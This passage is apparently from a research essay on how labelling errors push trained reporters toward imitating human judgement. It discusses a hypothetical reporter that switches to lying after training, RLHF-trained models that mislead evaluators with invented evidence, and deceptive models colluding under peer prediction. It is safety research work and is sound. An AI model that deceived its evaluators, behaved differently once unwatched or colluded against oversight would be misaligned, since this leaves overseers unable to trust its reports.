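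*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear models with very many features. The student copies the teacher's error one for one in whatever it has learned, and suppresses the teacher's random variation elsewhere. If the teacher cannot detect some feature, the student's accuracy has an upper limit, because matching the teacher means discarding information the student could have used. In the vault, the slight difference in how glass scatters light would be such information.

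Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a linear teacher and student with the same features and training method. The student can still become more accurate than the teacher, but only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's errors. Those errors may have come from random noise in the teacher's own training data, but they are systematic for the student because the trained teacher makes the same errors every time.

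This agrees with the earlier calculation in which the total loss advantage grows with the number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that more labels from a teacher eventually removed a student language model's lead. But when Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, they found some conditions under which additional labels only helped.

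Human labellers often rely on cues that are usually but not always right. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the model may judge by the background. The rare pictures with an unusual background form a minority group. A weak teacher of this kind labels new pictures for a stronger student, which is better at separating the animal from the background.

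For a linear version of this problem, Liu and colleagues prove that a student with enough labels always becomes more accurate than its teacher if the minority group makes up the same share of the student's pictures as of the teacher's. If the shares differ, the student may not surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Their experiments with image classifiers support this. They also found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped when the shares were far apart.

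Suppose the vault's labellers have learned from experience that robberies happen at night, so they tend to overlook those in daylight. By analogy, a strong reporter might improve on their labels if daytime robberies are as rare in its training videos as in the labellers' experience, but not if the trainers deliberately include many more of them. The analogy is limited because the teacher in this theory could have learned the right answer from more data, whereas a person watching a video of a perfect glass copy cannot tell it from the original, however many videos she has watched.

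Trainers who have only the supervisor's labels may be unable to tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same cases, labels and trained students, but different true answers. The student is more accurate than its supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. Without some correct labels, no method can do better than chance in both situations at judging whether the student is more accurate. With a limited number of correct labels, trainers can tell the two situations apart.

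## Whether this amounts to adversarial selection

Trainers who can't check a reporter's answers in hard cases may want to prepare for the worst reporter that training could have produced. Adversarial selection is the assumption that training yields the most harmful model among all those that fit the data well enough. If training selects the model with the best fit, predictable label errors rule out the truthful reporter. This makes the assumption look reasonable, but a reporter that copies people's mistakes is not necessarily the most harmful one.

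### Fit, simplicity and harm

Suppose training picks one reporter from a large set. It could pick the one with the lowest loss, but several may tie. An inductive bias can break the tie, for instance by favouring the reporter with the shortest description. An adversary would instead set a limit on the loss and pick the reporter within that limit that will do the most harm later.

Let L(m) be the training loss of a reporter m, K(m) the length of its description, and D(m) the harm it does after training. Selection by lowest loss minimises L, and an inductive bias towards short descriptions then minimises K among the reporters with the lowest L. An adversary instead maximises D among the reporters with L(m) ≤ τ, where τ is the tolerated loss.

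In an invented example, the trainers have 10,000 labels, of which 100 are false because people mistook glass copies for the diamond. As before, a patch for glass copies takes 200 bits, and the human simulator takes 5,000 bits more than the truthful reporter. After training, the vault's AI considers 100 plans that lose the diamond, and the predictor models all of them correctly. Of these plans, 30 involve a visible theft, 20 use a glass copy, and 50 use tricks that people can't detect and that never came up in training.

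Training could also produce a fourth reporter, the switching reporter, which matches every label by working like the patched reporter until training ends. Afterwards, it answers "yes" whenever the diamond is gone. The switch adds 50 bits to the patched reporter.

| Reporter | Labels missed, of 10,000 | Extra bits of description | Later thefts reported as safe, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100 | 0 | 0 |
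| Patched | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 5,000 | 70 |
| Switching | 0 | 250 | 100 |

Selection by lowest loss excludes the truthful reporter but doesn't distinguish among the other three, although they differ enormously in the harm they do. A preference for short descriptions picks the patched reporter. It can't pick the switching reporter, which is the adversary's choice, because that one consists of the patched reporter plus a switch and so takes longer to describe.

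The next table shows what happens if the labels are perfect, or if training tolerates some disagreement with faulty ones. With perfect labels, the switching reporter doesn't need a patch.

| How training picks | Perfect labels, all matched | 1% false labels, all matched | 1% false labels, up to 1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reporter that fits | Truthful, simulator or switching | Patched, simulator or switching | Any of the four |
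| Shortest description that fits | Truthful | Patched | Truthful |
| Most harmful reporter that fits | Switching | Switching | Switching |

If training allows a reporter to disagree with 1% of the labels, the truthful reporter is a candidate again, and a preference for short descriptions will select it if it is the simplest candidate. The allowance doesn't help if the predictor's concepts are so far from human ones that the human simulator is simpler.

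Loosening the limit on the loss never helps against an adversary, because the larger set of candidates still contains every harmful reporter from the smaller one. Any limit that admits the truthful reporter also admits the human simulator, which fits the labels better. In this example, the adversary picks the switching reporter even when the labels are perfect. If training worked like an adversary, label errors would hardly matter, because the owner would lose the diamond anyway.

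Christiano and colleagues expect realistic training to exclude reporters that change their answers arbitrarily, like the one that says "banana" in 2022. They are less confident about a model that reasons about how to achieve a low loss. If it is capable enough, it can probably tell when a case could not have come up in training, and they think it might then behave pathologically. The switching reporter is therefore a concern for some kinds of model, but not because of errors in the labels.

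### Errors favour human answers, whether or not they are harmful

In the example, the 100 false labels favour the human simulator over the truthful reporter, but they do not favour the switching reporter over the human simulator, because no label rewards behaviour after training. Assuming an adversary is too pessimistic here, since it adds a preference for harm that the labels do not contain.

Many human mistakes are fairly harmless to copy. If labellers say that the diamond is gone whenever the camera is at an odd angle, a reporter that copies this mistake raises false alarms, and the owner rejects some good plans. An adversary would have no use for this mistake, but training pushes towards it as strongly as towards mistaking a glass copy for the diamond, if the two mistakes are equally common and predictable.

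Even an adversary can cause only a limited share of false answers in cases like those in training. Suppose that a share e of the labels is false and that a reporter disagrees with a share d of the labels. Each of its false answers either matches a false label or disagrees with the label, so at most a share e + d of its answers can be false. If 1% of the labels are false and the reporter matches every label, the limit is 1%. If it may also disagree with 1% of the labels, the limit is 2%. The limit holds approximately for new cases if they come from the same source and the training set is large enough that every available reporter gives false answers at about the same rate on new cases as in training.

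The switching reporter can exceed this limit only because something, even if just the date, distinguishes the later cases from the training cases. The limit also weakens when the mix of cases changes. If some kinds of case become up to w times as common as they were in training, the share of false answers can rise to w(e + d). If e + d is 1%, the share could reach 10% when some kinds of case become ten times as common, and 100% when they become a hundred times as common. Even one false answer can be enough to lose the diamond.

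The adversary assumption has a second drawback. To protect against an adversary, researchers might try to prove that every best-fitting model is safe in some respect, for example that none of them switches after training. Such a proof could exclude the worst reporter in the table, but it could not make the outcome truthful. When the labels contain predictable errors, the truthful reporter is not among the best-fitting models, so a more powerful training method would only make it more certain that training ends with one of them. A useful guarantee would have to cover models with a slightly higher loss and separate the truthful reporter from the rest by something other than fit.

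### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center works on worst cases, but its method doesn't assume an adversary. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a test case where it might fail. The builder explains which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may object that this is implausible and ask for more details, hoping to find a contradiction. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

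To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question and knows that its answer is unambiguously wrong. The bad reporter must also be one that training might plausibly produce, so a reporter that starts to lie on an arbitrary date wouldn't count.

One round of the game shows how this restricts the breaker. The builder suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer happens to consider only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong.

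The breaker responds with a different reporter, which still reasons in human terms but as thoroughly as it can, so it considers all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has understood the trick, but it will miss a later attack that relies on physics unknown to people. If there were a literal adversary, the breaker could have skipped this work and named the switching reporter in every round.

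Christiano and colleagues count a strategy as a failure if it breaks down in even one plausible case, however unlikely. A successful counterexample therefore shows only that training could plausibly go wrong. They use this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that researchers can do much of this work on simple or extreme toy cases, since a method that should always work must work there too. He guessed that they had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of disaster.

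In the discussion of that post, one reader compared AI to bridges. Most conceivable bridges would fall down, but only a fool would bet on a real bridge collapsing on the day it is finished. This is a good objection to judging a training method by the worst model it could produce. Another reader replied that the comparison relies on somebody being able to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. The builder's task is to supply such a design. More recently, ARC has hoped to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure by using the structure that training adds to it.

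### A theorem about feedback without mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback on a system's answers can't guarantee honesty, and their theorem doesn't assume an adversary either. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net but also has nodes for the system's decisions and its reward. They define an agent as a rule that specifies how to answer under every change in conditions, such as when weather reports start to come from a hotter country. An agent is robustly capable under a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

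The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under other conditions. The training method rewards answers regardless of how the system produced them. Each question is about the value of one variable, and the system answers with a single value instead of a probability.

The theorem also requires training to be indifferent among the agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues mean by this that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of these agents. A method with an unknown inductive bias could therefore still count as indifferent. If developers knew that a method favoured honest agents, it wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

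In the theorem, an honest agent and one that gives the evaluator's best guess do equally well in training, so nobody can rule out from the feedback alone that training will produce the dishonest one. The theorem gives no probability for that outcome, whereas an adversary would make it certain.

Friedl and colleagues prove a separate theorem for an evaluator who makes mistakes in training. They call a mistake learnable if the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's answer. When the system knows the true answer to a yes-or-no question, a mistake is learnable if people are usually wrong in a kind of case that the system can recognise, as with the glass copies but not the dim videos. Under the theorem, if any mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, whatever the inductive bias.

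Friedl and colleagues conclude that each of these agents is an evaluation simulator. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because it derives the best answer only for questions the evaluator gets wrong. A patched reporter gives the same answers to these questions, and so does the switching reporter until training ends. Like selection by lowest loss, the theorem rules out the truthful reporter but doesn't distinguish between the other three.

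The theorem also assumes that the system's answers don't change anything else that its reward depends on. This assumption fits a reporter that answers questions about a fixed set of videos, but not a model that writes arguments for people to judge, because an argument can change what they believe.

### When a model influences what people judge

Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguished two distributions of questions in the institute's 2025 post on systematic human error. A natural distribution might be the questions people normally get. An induced distribution is the questions they get once trained AI systems influence what they are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of natural questions, but if the systems concentrate on that 1%, people could be wrong about nearly every question they see.

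This is the closest ordinary training comes to an adversary. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's wrong answers that contain invented statistics and 40% of its other wrong answers. If 5% of wrong answers contain invented statistics, people accept 42.5% overall. Training rewards accepted answers, so invented statistics become more common. Once every wrong answer contains them, people accept 90%, although their judgement is no worse than before.

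*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of change in two small language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to imitate human ratings and then training the language model to get high scores from it. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, people had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

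For the reading questions, the researchers compared a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments with a general one based on users' preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. In an earlier trial, people had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often people misjudged the models' outputs before and after this training.

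| Task and reward | All outputs misjudged, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the rate at which people approved of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different choice of questions. People didn't make less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

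In its wrong answers, the reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, a program that passed every test its evaluator wrote passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program passed 58.3% of them, but often failed the evaluator's first test.

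The researchers also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now far out of date, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often current systems mislead people.

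This training rewarded approval, not harm, and the wrong answers that survived were the persuasive ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same from AI agents that do safety research. Even if the agents don't want to sabotage the work, training on human approval will concentrate their mistakes in the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch.

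Reviewing alone has part of this effect. Suppose a set of research papers contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. About 4.5 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones remain, so the share of subtle errors rises from a tenth to two thirds. If trainers then reward the agents for papers that pass review, subtle errors could become more common in new papers too.

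Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment shows about a future system. Later experiments often correct such misjudgements in other fields, but an overconfident AI safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch.

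Human error and harm may not be independent here. One participant in an online discussion of debate remarked that people like to believe a new safety scheme will work. If reviewers prefer good news, training for their approval will favour mistakes that make a system look safer than it is. An adversary would choose the same kind of mistake, but would also look for the most damaging ones.

### An opponent who may overwrite answers

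Irving's post also describes using a deliberate adversary as a safeguard. The approach builds on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a statement and people judge only small parts of the argument. One system, Alice, tries to convince the judge that the statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The usual analysis of debate allows for random human errors but not systematic ones.

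Irving replaces this with the assumption that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

If ε is 0.1% and there are a million equally likely questions, Bob can mark 1,000 of them. Suppose Alice's case for a vault plan depends on one person's judgement that a stone is a real diamond. Bob marks that question, changes the answer and wins. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that would survive any 1,000 wrong answers. Irving is less sure about debaters with limited computing power, who could account only for sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

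This protection depends on which distribution of questions ε refers to. If people are wrong about 0.1% of natural questions, but the debaters mostly ask them questions from that 0.1%, Alice can build her case on false answers that Bob's quota doesn't cover. Developers can run the trained debaters to see what distribution of questions they ask, but may not know the natural distribution. The limit on human error is an assumption for either distribution.

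Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Cliff says whether to mark a question, and the developers reset him each time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. They test him on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considered building him up gradually during the debate, but didn't know how when branches of the argument contain overlapping questions.

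Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked in the comments how anyone could choose ε. To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need correct answers, which they lack for many important questions. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide more accurate answers. Comparing those answers with ordinary ones would give some information about ε, if researchers know the distribution of questions.

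He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. This would set ε by what keeps the debates useful rather than by what is safe. Irving conceded that this wasn't a great option, but expected to need it for a number of safety settings.

Dai also doubted that Alice could win often enough. He imagined replacing the human judges with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Bob can mark a fraction ε of all possible programs and overwrite the oracle's answers about them. The debate is about one program, and only a tiny share of all programs are relevant to it, so Bob can mark every relevant one. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob makes his rule after seeing the question. He does in the version with Cliff, so the objection applies to that version.

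Bob is therefore too powerful in much the same way that the adversary assumption is too strong. Human mistakes follow patterns in how people think, and there is no reason to expect them to cover exactly the questions Alice needs. A protocol that guards against every possible set of mistakes of a given size will reject many sound arguments.

In a related online discussion, one participant hoped for debates that report uncertainty when the questions they induce differ too much from those people usually get right. In the same way, physicists could know the range in which they had tested Newton's laws before they knew what would replace them. Another participant pointed out that nobody can specify the range of questions on which people's philosophical theories are reliable. A practical worry was that if too many important questions fall outside the reliable range, developers who restrict themselves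 to it will fall behind those who don't.

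## Ways to remove the advantage or tolerate it

Trainers who can't prevent every labelling mistake can try to reduce the effect of those mistakes. In their appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues propose using a more error-tolerant loss, having an AI critic point out possible mistakes, learning from fewer labels, and rechecking labels that affect the reporter unusually strongly. The reporter still learns from human judgements in all four approaches, but some newer methods try to depend on those judgements less.

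### A more forgiving loss

The comparison rule from Christiano and colleagues penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, which is much more lenient than requiring an exact match. Suppose a labeller watches 1,000 videos of the vault, and each alternative gives the opposite answer about the diamond.

| Videos | What the labeller does | Truthful reporter's penalties, exact match | Truthful reporter's penalties, comparison |
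|---|---|---|---|
| 940 clear videos | Judges them correctly, but words 400 of the answers differently from the reporter | 400 | 0 |
| 50 dim videos | Guesses, and gets 20 wrong | 20 | 0 |
| 10 glass copies | Is certain that she sees the diamond | 10 | 10 |

A human simulator that predicts her wording and her guesses is never penalised under either rule, so its advantage falls from 430 answers to 10. In the dim videos she isn't sure enough to call either answer worse, but she confidently marks a truthful "no" about a glass copy as worse than a false "yes".

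The rule also removes information, because it penalizes no answer about a dim video. The reporter therefore learns nothing from those videos, and its answers about them depend on its inductive bias.

The result also depends on where the alternative answers come from. If the trainers drew them from the reporter itself, a truthful reporter that always answers "no" to a glass copy would never give the labeller a "yes" to compare with the "no", and the last ten penalties would disappear. But a reporter that always gave the same false answer about a clear video would also avoid a penalty for it, so the trainers need some alternatives that the reporter would not have given.

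### Fewer false labels, or fewer labels

An AI critic deals with the confident mistakes that remain by pointing out ways the labeller might be wrong, for example that the stone's reflection looks slightly odd. She can then withdraw her judgement. Christiano and colleagues think this is relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, the truth and people's judgements, because such an AI must have a clear model of how people reason. The critic doesn't have to be right, because if it raises a mistaken doubt, the trainers lose only one good label, which they can usually do without.

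Suppose the trainers have 10,000 confident labels, of which 100 are false because of glass copies. The critic's doubts lead people to withdraw 95 of the false labels and 1,900 of the correct ones. That leaves 5 false labels among 8,005. The simulator's total advantage under log loss falls from 808 bits to about 60, so a 200-bit patch for glass copies is no longer worth adding.

However, people may withdraw nearly every label on videos that could show a glass copy. The reporter then has hardly any examples of glass copies, true or false, to learn from. Christiano and colleagues also concede that a sophisticated enough AI may be able to make a person doubt anything. They imagine guarding against this with techniques such as debate or iterated amplification, in which AI systems that people already have reason to trust help people supervise the next ones. The remedy therefore needs a trustworthy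 critic. If the trainers reward the critic for raising doubts that people find convincing, it may never learn to raise the ones that people wrongly dismiss.

Learning from fewer labels reduces the total advantage without anyone having to notice a mistake. At the same 1% error rate, going from 10,000 labels to 1,000 reduces it from 808 bits to about 81, which is again fewer bits than the patch takes. The advantage per label stays the same, so this helps only if the inductive bias favours the truthful reporter by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of labels falls.

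With too few labels, a preference for the shortest total description would pick a useless reporter over the truthful one. Christiano's invented figure for the truthful reporter's translation was 10,000 bits, while a reporter that answers 50% to every question has a loss of only 1,000 bits on 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

A reporter can learn faster by reusing parts of the predictor, but one of those parts may be a model of people, which can favour a reporter that predicts human answers over one that reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that trainers would have to work hard to keep this reuse from biasing the reporter towards imitating humans.

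The last of their four remedies is to take the most care with the labels that matter most. Extreme caution about a billion labels may cost too much, but the trainers could find situations in which a truthful reporter and a human simulator would disagree, keep these out of training, and estimate which training labels most affect the reporter's answers there. Influence functions use the gradient of the loss to approximate how an answer would change if one label were missing, without retraining the reporter. The trainers would then discard the most influential labels or relabel those cases more carefully.

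Testing the influence of individual labels works best when a few labels decide the outcome. With a million labels and a 200-bit patch, 12 mislabelled glass copies were just enough to make the patch worthwhile, so removing any one of them would make it no longer worthwhile. With 1,000 mislabelled copies, removing one changes almost nothing. Each label then looks harmless, although together they decide the outcome. The trainers would have to test the influence of whole groups of labels, which means guessing what the mistakes have in common.

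A label can also be surprising because it is correct. If the reporter already tends to predict human answers, a correct "no" from a staged robbery will stand out when the video seems to show the diamond. Discarding that label would remove some of the best evidence against the simulator. Labelling the case again helps only if the second labeller has better information than the first.

### Estimating the labellers' errors

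Trainers can leave the labels uncorrected, model each one as the truth altered by an error process, and estimate both the truth and the error process from the data. Dawid and Skene (1979) did this for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their model estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

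The model gives every labeller a table of error rates. In the notation of Toloka, a data-labelling company whose software includes the method,

Pr(yⱼʷ = k | zⱼ = c) = eʷ[k, c]

where zⱼ is the true answer in case j, yⱼʷ is the answer from labeller w, and eʷ[k, c] is how often that labeller answers k when the truth is c. The program alternates between two steps. It uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each true answer is, then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again.

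It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, but agreement between people contains some information about it. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 82% of videos, and each of them agrees with Carl on 74%. Assume that they make their mistakes independently, and equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. If two people are right with probabilities a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so

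2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three pairs give three equations, which have two solutions. Either Ann and Ben are right 90% of the time and Carl 80%, or Ann and Ben are right 10% of the time and Carl 20%. The labels fit both equally well, so the trainers have to assume that people are usually right in order to choose the first.

The assumption of independent mistakes is harder to defend, and the method helps only against mistakes that people don't share. When all three people mistake a glass copy for the diamond, their agreement counts as strong evidence in the model. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the calculated probability that the diamond is there is 99.7%.

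The trainers could let the error rates depend on the case as well as the labeller. The truthful reporter would then pass its answer to an error model, which would predict that people say "yes" to glass copies. Together they could fit the labels as well as a human simulator does, which would remove the simulator's loss advantage.

But the labels would no longer determine which part contains the truth. The glass-copy labels could be explained by the diamond being gone and people being fooled, or by the diamond being there and people being right. Both explanations predict "yes" with the same probability, so more labels of this kind can't distinguish them. Simplicity can't either, because the rule for glass copies takes 200 bits as part of the error model and about as many as a patch to the reporter. An error model that depends only on the labeller and the true answer doesn't remove the simulator's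 advantage on glass copies. An error model flexible enough to remove it can also explain any disagreement between the reporter and the labels as human error.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a similar result about inferring what irrational people want from what they do. Behaviour depends on a person's goals and the way she pursues them, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. The corresponding explanation of labels is that people never make mistakes and the word "diamond" covers good glass copies.

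To separate truth from error, trainers need information from outside the labels, such as staged robberies or reliable knowledge of when people can be trusted. Irving's debate rule requires only a limit on how often people are wrong, but trainers can't get that limit from the labels either.

### Looking for the truth without labels

If the trainers use no human labels, the reporter has no labelling mistakes to copy. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to find what a model represents as true from its internal state or its own predictions. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), they give a language model a claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record its internal activity each time. They then look for a pattern in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A pattern that tracks truth should do this because a claim and its denial can't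 both be true.

A labeller's opinion can pass the same test. She believes either that the diamond is there or that it isn't, so a predictor that represents her opinion contains another pattern with the right logical form. The method may find whichever is more prominent.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much distractions affect accuracy. Using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared several unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on simple labelled examples in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. In one experiment, the methods had to tell correct solutions to school maths problems from incorrect ones, and the researchers added a distraction to one solution of each pair, chosen at random. When the distraction was a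 character in the prompt agreeing with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different tense by less than 2.

Political leaning was a stronger distraction. Canavan and colleagues took statements from a fact-checking website and asked whether each was factually correct. Every method except one, a kind of ensemble, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods mostly found the same feature whichever question the prompt asked.

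Rare events were also a problem. The researchers used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and measured how often a method rated a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75. It was trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, so the shortage of malicious commands didn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller. A vault has the same imbalance, because most of its videos will show no one stealing the diamond.

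The methods also failed to indicate when a question had no answer available to the model. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, their confidence was about as high for the value judgements as for the maths. An owner relying on such a method could not tell whether the predictor understands a plan.

Combining several unsupervised patterns, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped with some of these problems but not reliably. Christiano and colleagues had recommended another kind of ensemble for practical use, in which the owner trains many different reporters and rejects a plan if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter then has to detect the theft, but each added reporter can also raise false alarms. If 20 reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 2% of good plans, the owner rejects about a third of the good plans. Christiano and colleagues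 add that the argument for this ensemble fails if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms, or for being different for its own sake.

An unsupervised method such as CCS finds a pattern that separates claims into two groups, but the pattern doesn't show which group is true, just as the agreement between Ann, Ben and Carl didn't show whether they were usually right. In the experiments, the researchers labelled the groups whichever way fitted the correct answers better, but a vault owner wouldn't have those answers. Without them, people may not notice that a method has found political leaning or human opinion until it fails in use. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, or weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic.

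### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from research on how to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, before and after seeing the answer of another. The score of the participant whose answer the expert has just seen is

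log Pr(other's answer | this answer) − log Pr(other's answer).

An answer earns two bits if it raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 1/8 to 1/2, and loses one bit if it lowers that probability to 1/16. The expert never judges whether an answer is right, so a participant gains nothing by impressing the expert.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a larger and more varied group can largely make up for differences in what the models expect of one another. In the simpler case where all the models have the same expectations, a known theorem shows that no model can expect to do better by lying if all the others answer honestly, and that no other stable arrangement gives a higher reward. Some may give an equal reward, however. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", the answers would predict one another just as well.

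Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores. One of the four participants that supplied the answers was instructed to deceive. The training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

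A weak expert may be an advantage, because an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on the answer it sees. An honest answer then helps it more, and a deceptive one misleads it more. In the tests of deception, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. But the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

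Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest. In another test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a challenging open problem.

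In the vault, reporters could behave like colluders without coordinating. If several of them train on the same faulty labels and become human simulators, they will all answer "yes" to a glass copy, so each "yes" predicts the others. A truthful "no" might still help an expert predict those answers if it knows how glass copies fool people, but a weak expert may not know this. The theorem also defines honesty as reporting one's own private answer. A human simulator that never uses what the predictor knows about the theft has no other answer to report, so it can be honest in this sense and still tell the owner that her stolen diamond is in the vault.

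### Describing the evaluator during training

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the faulty feedback but adds a description of where it came from. In the vault, one training example might come with the note "the labeller watched the video once" and another with "the labeller examined the stone". The reporter can then link a mistake to the labeller described in the note instead of treating it as part of the right answer. Predicting mistakes is still an advantage during training, but afterwards the owner asks her question with a note that describes an ideal labeller, hoping this will keep the mistakes out of the answer.

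One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political articles, each with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. No training article was neutral. When the researchers then asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases if the training articles had come with correct descriptions of their slant, and in about 50% if the descriptions were missing or shuffled. The original model, which had not trained on the slanted articles, reached 82.0% with the same request but refused more often. Correct descriptions therefore prevented some of the damage from the slanted articles, but the model was still less even-handed than before it trained on them.

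In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt described. Suggestibility ranged from 50% to 150% during training. The researchers then tested the model with prompts that described it as 0%.

| Training | Wrong answers that the model accepted | Accuracy |
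|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In six of them the model learned to respond strongly to the descriptions, while in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

Going from 50% to 0% suggestibility is easier than it looks, because at any level below 100% training already rewarded rejecting a wrong answer more than accepting it. Training with the stricter evaluators had therefore reinforced the right behaviour. But the vault's training data may include no labeller who can recognise a perfect glass copy. If so, responding correctly to a description of such a labeller would require behaviour that training never rewarded.

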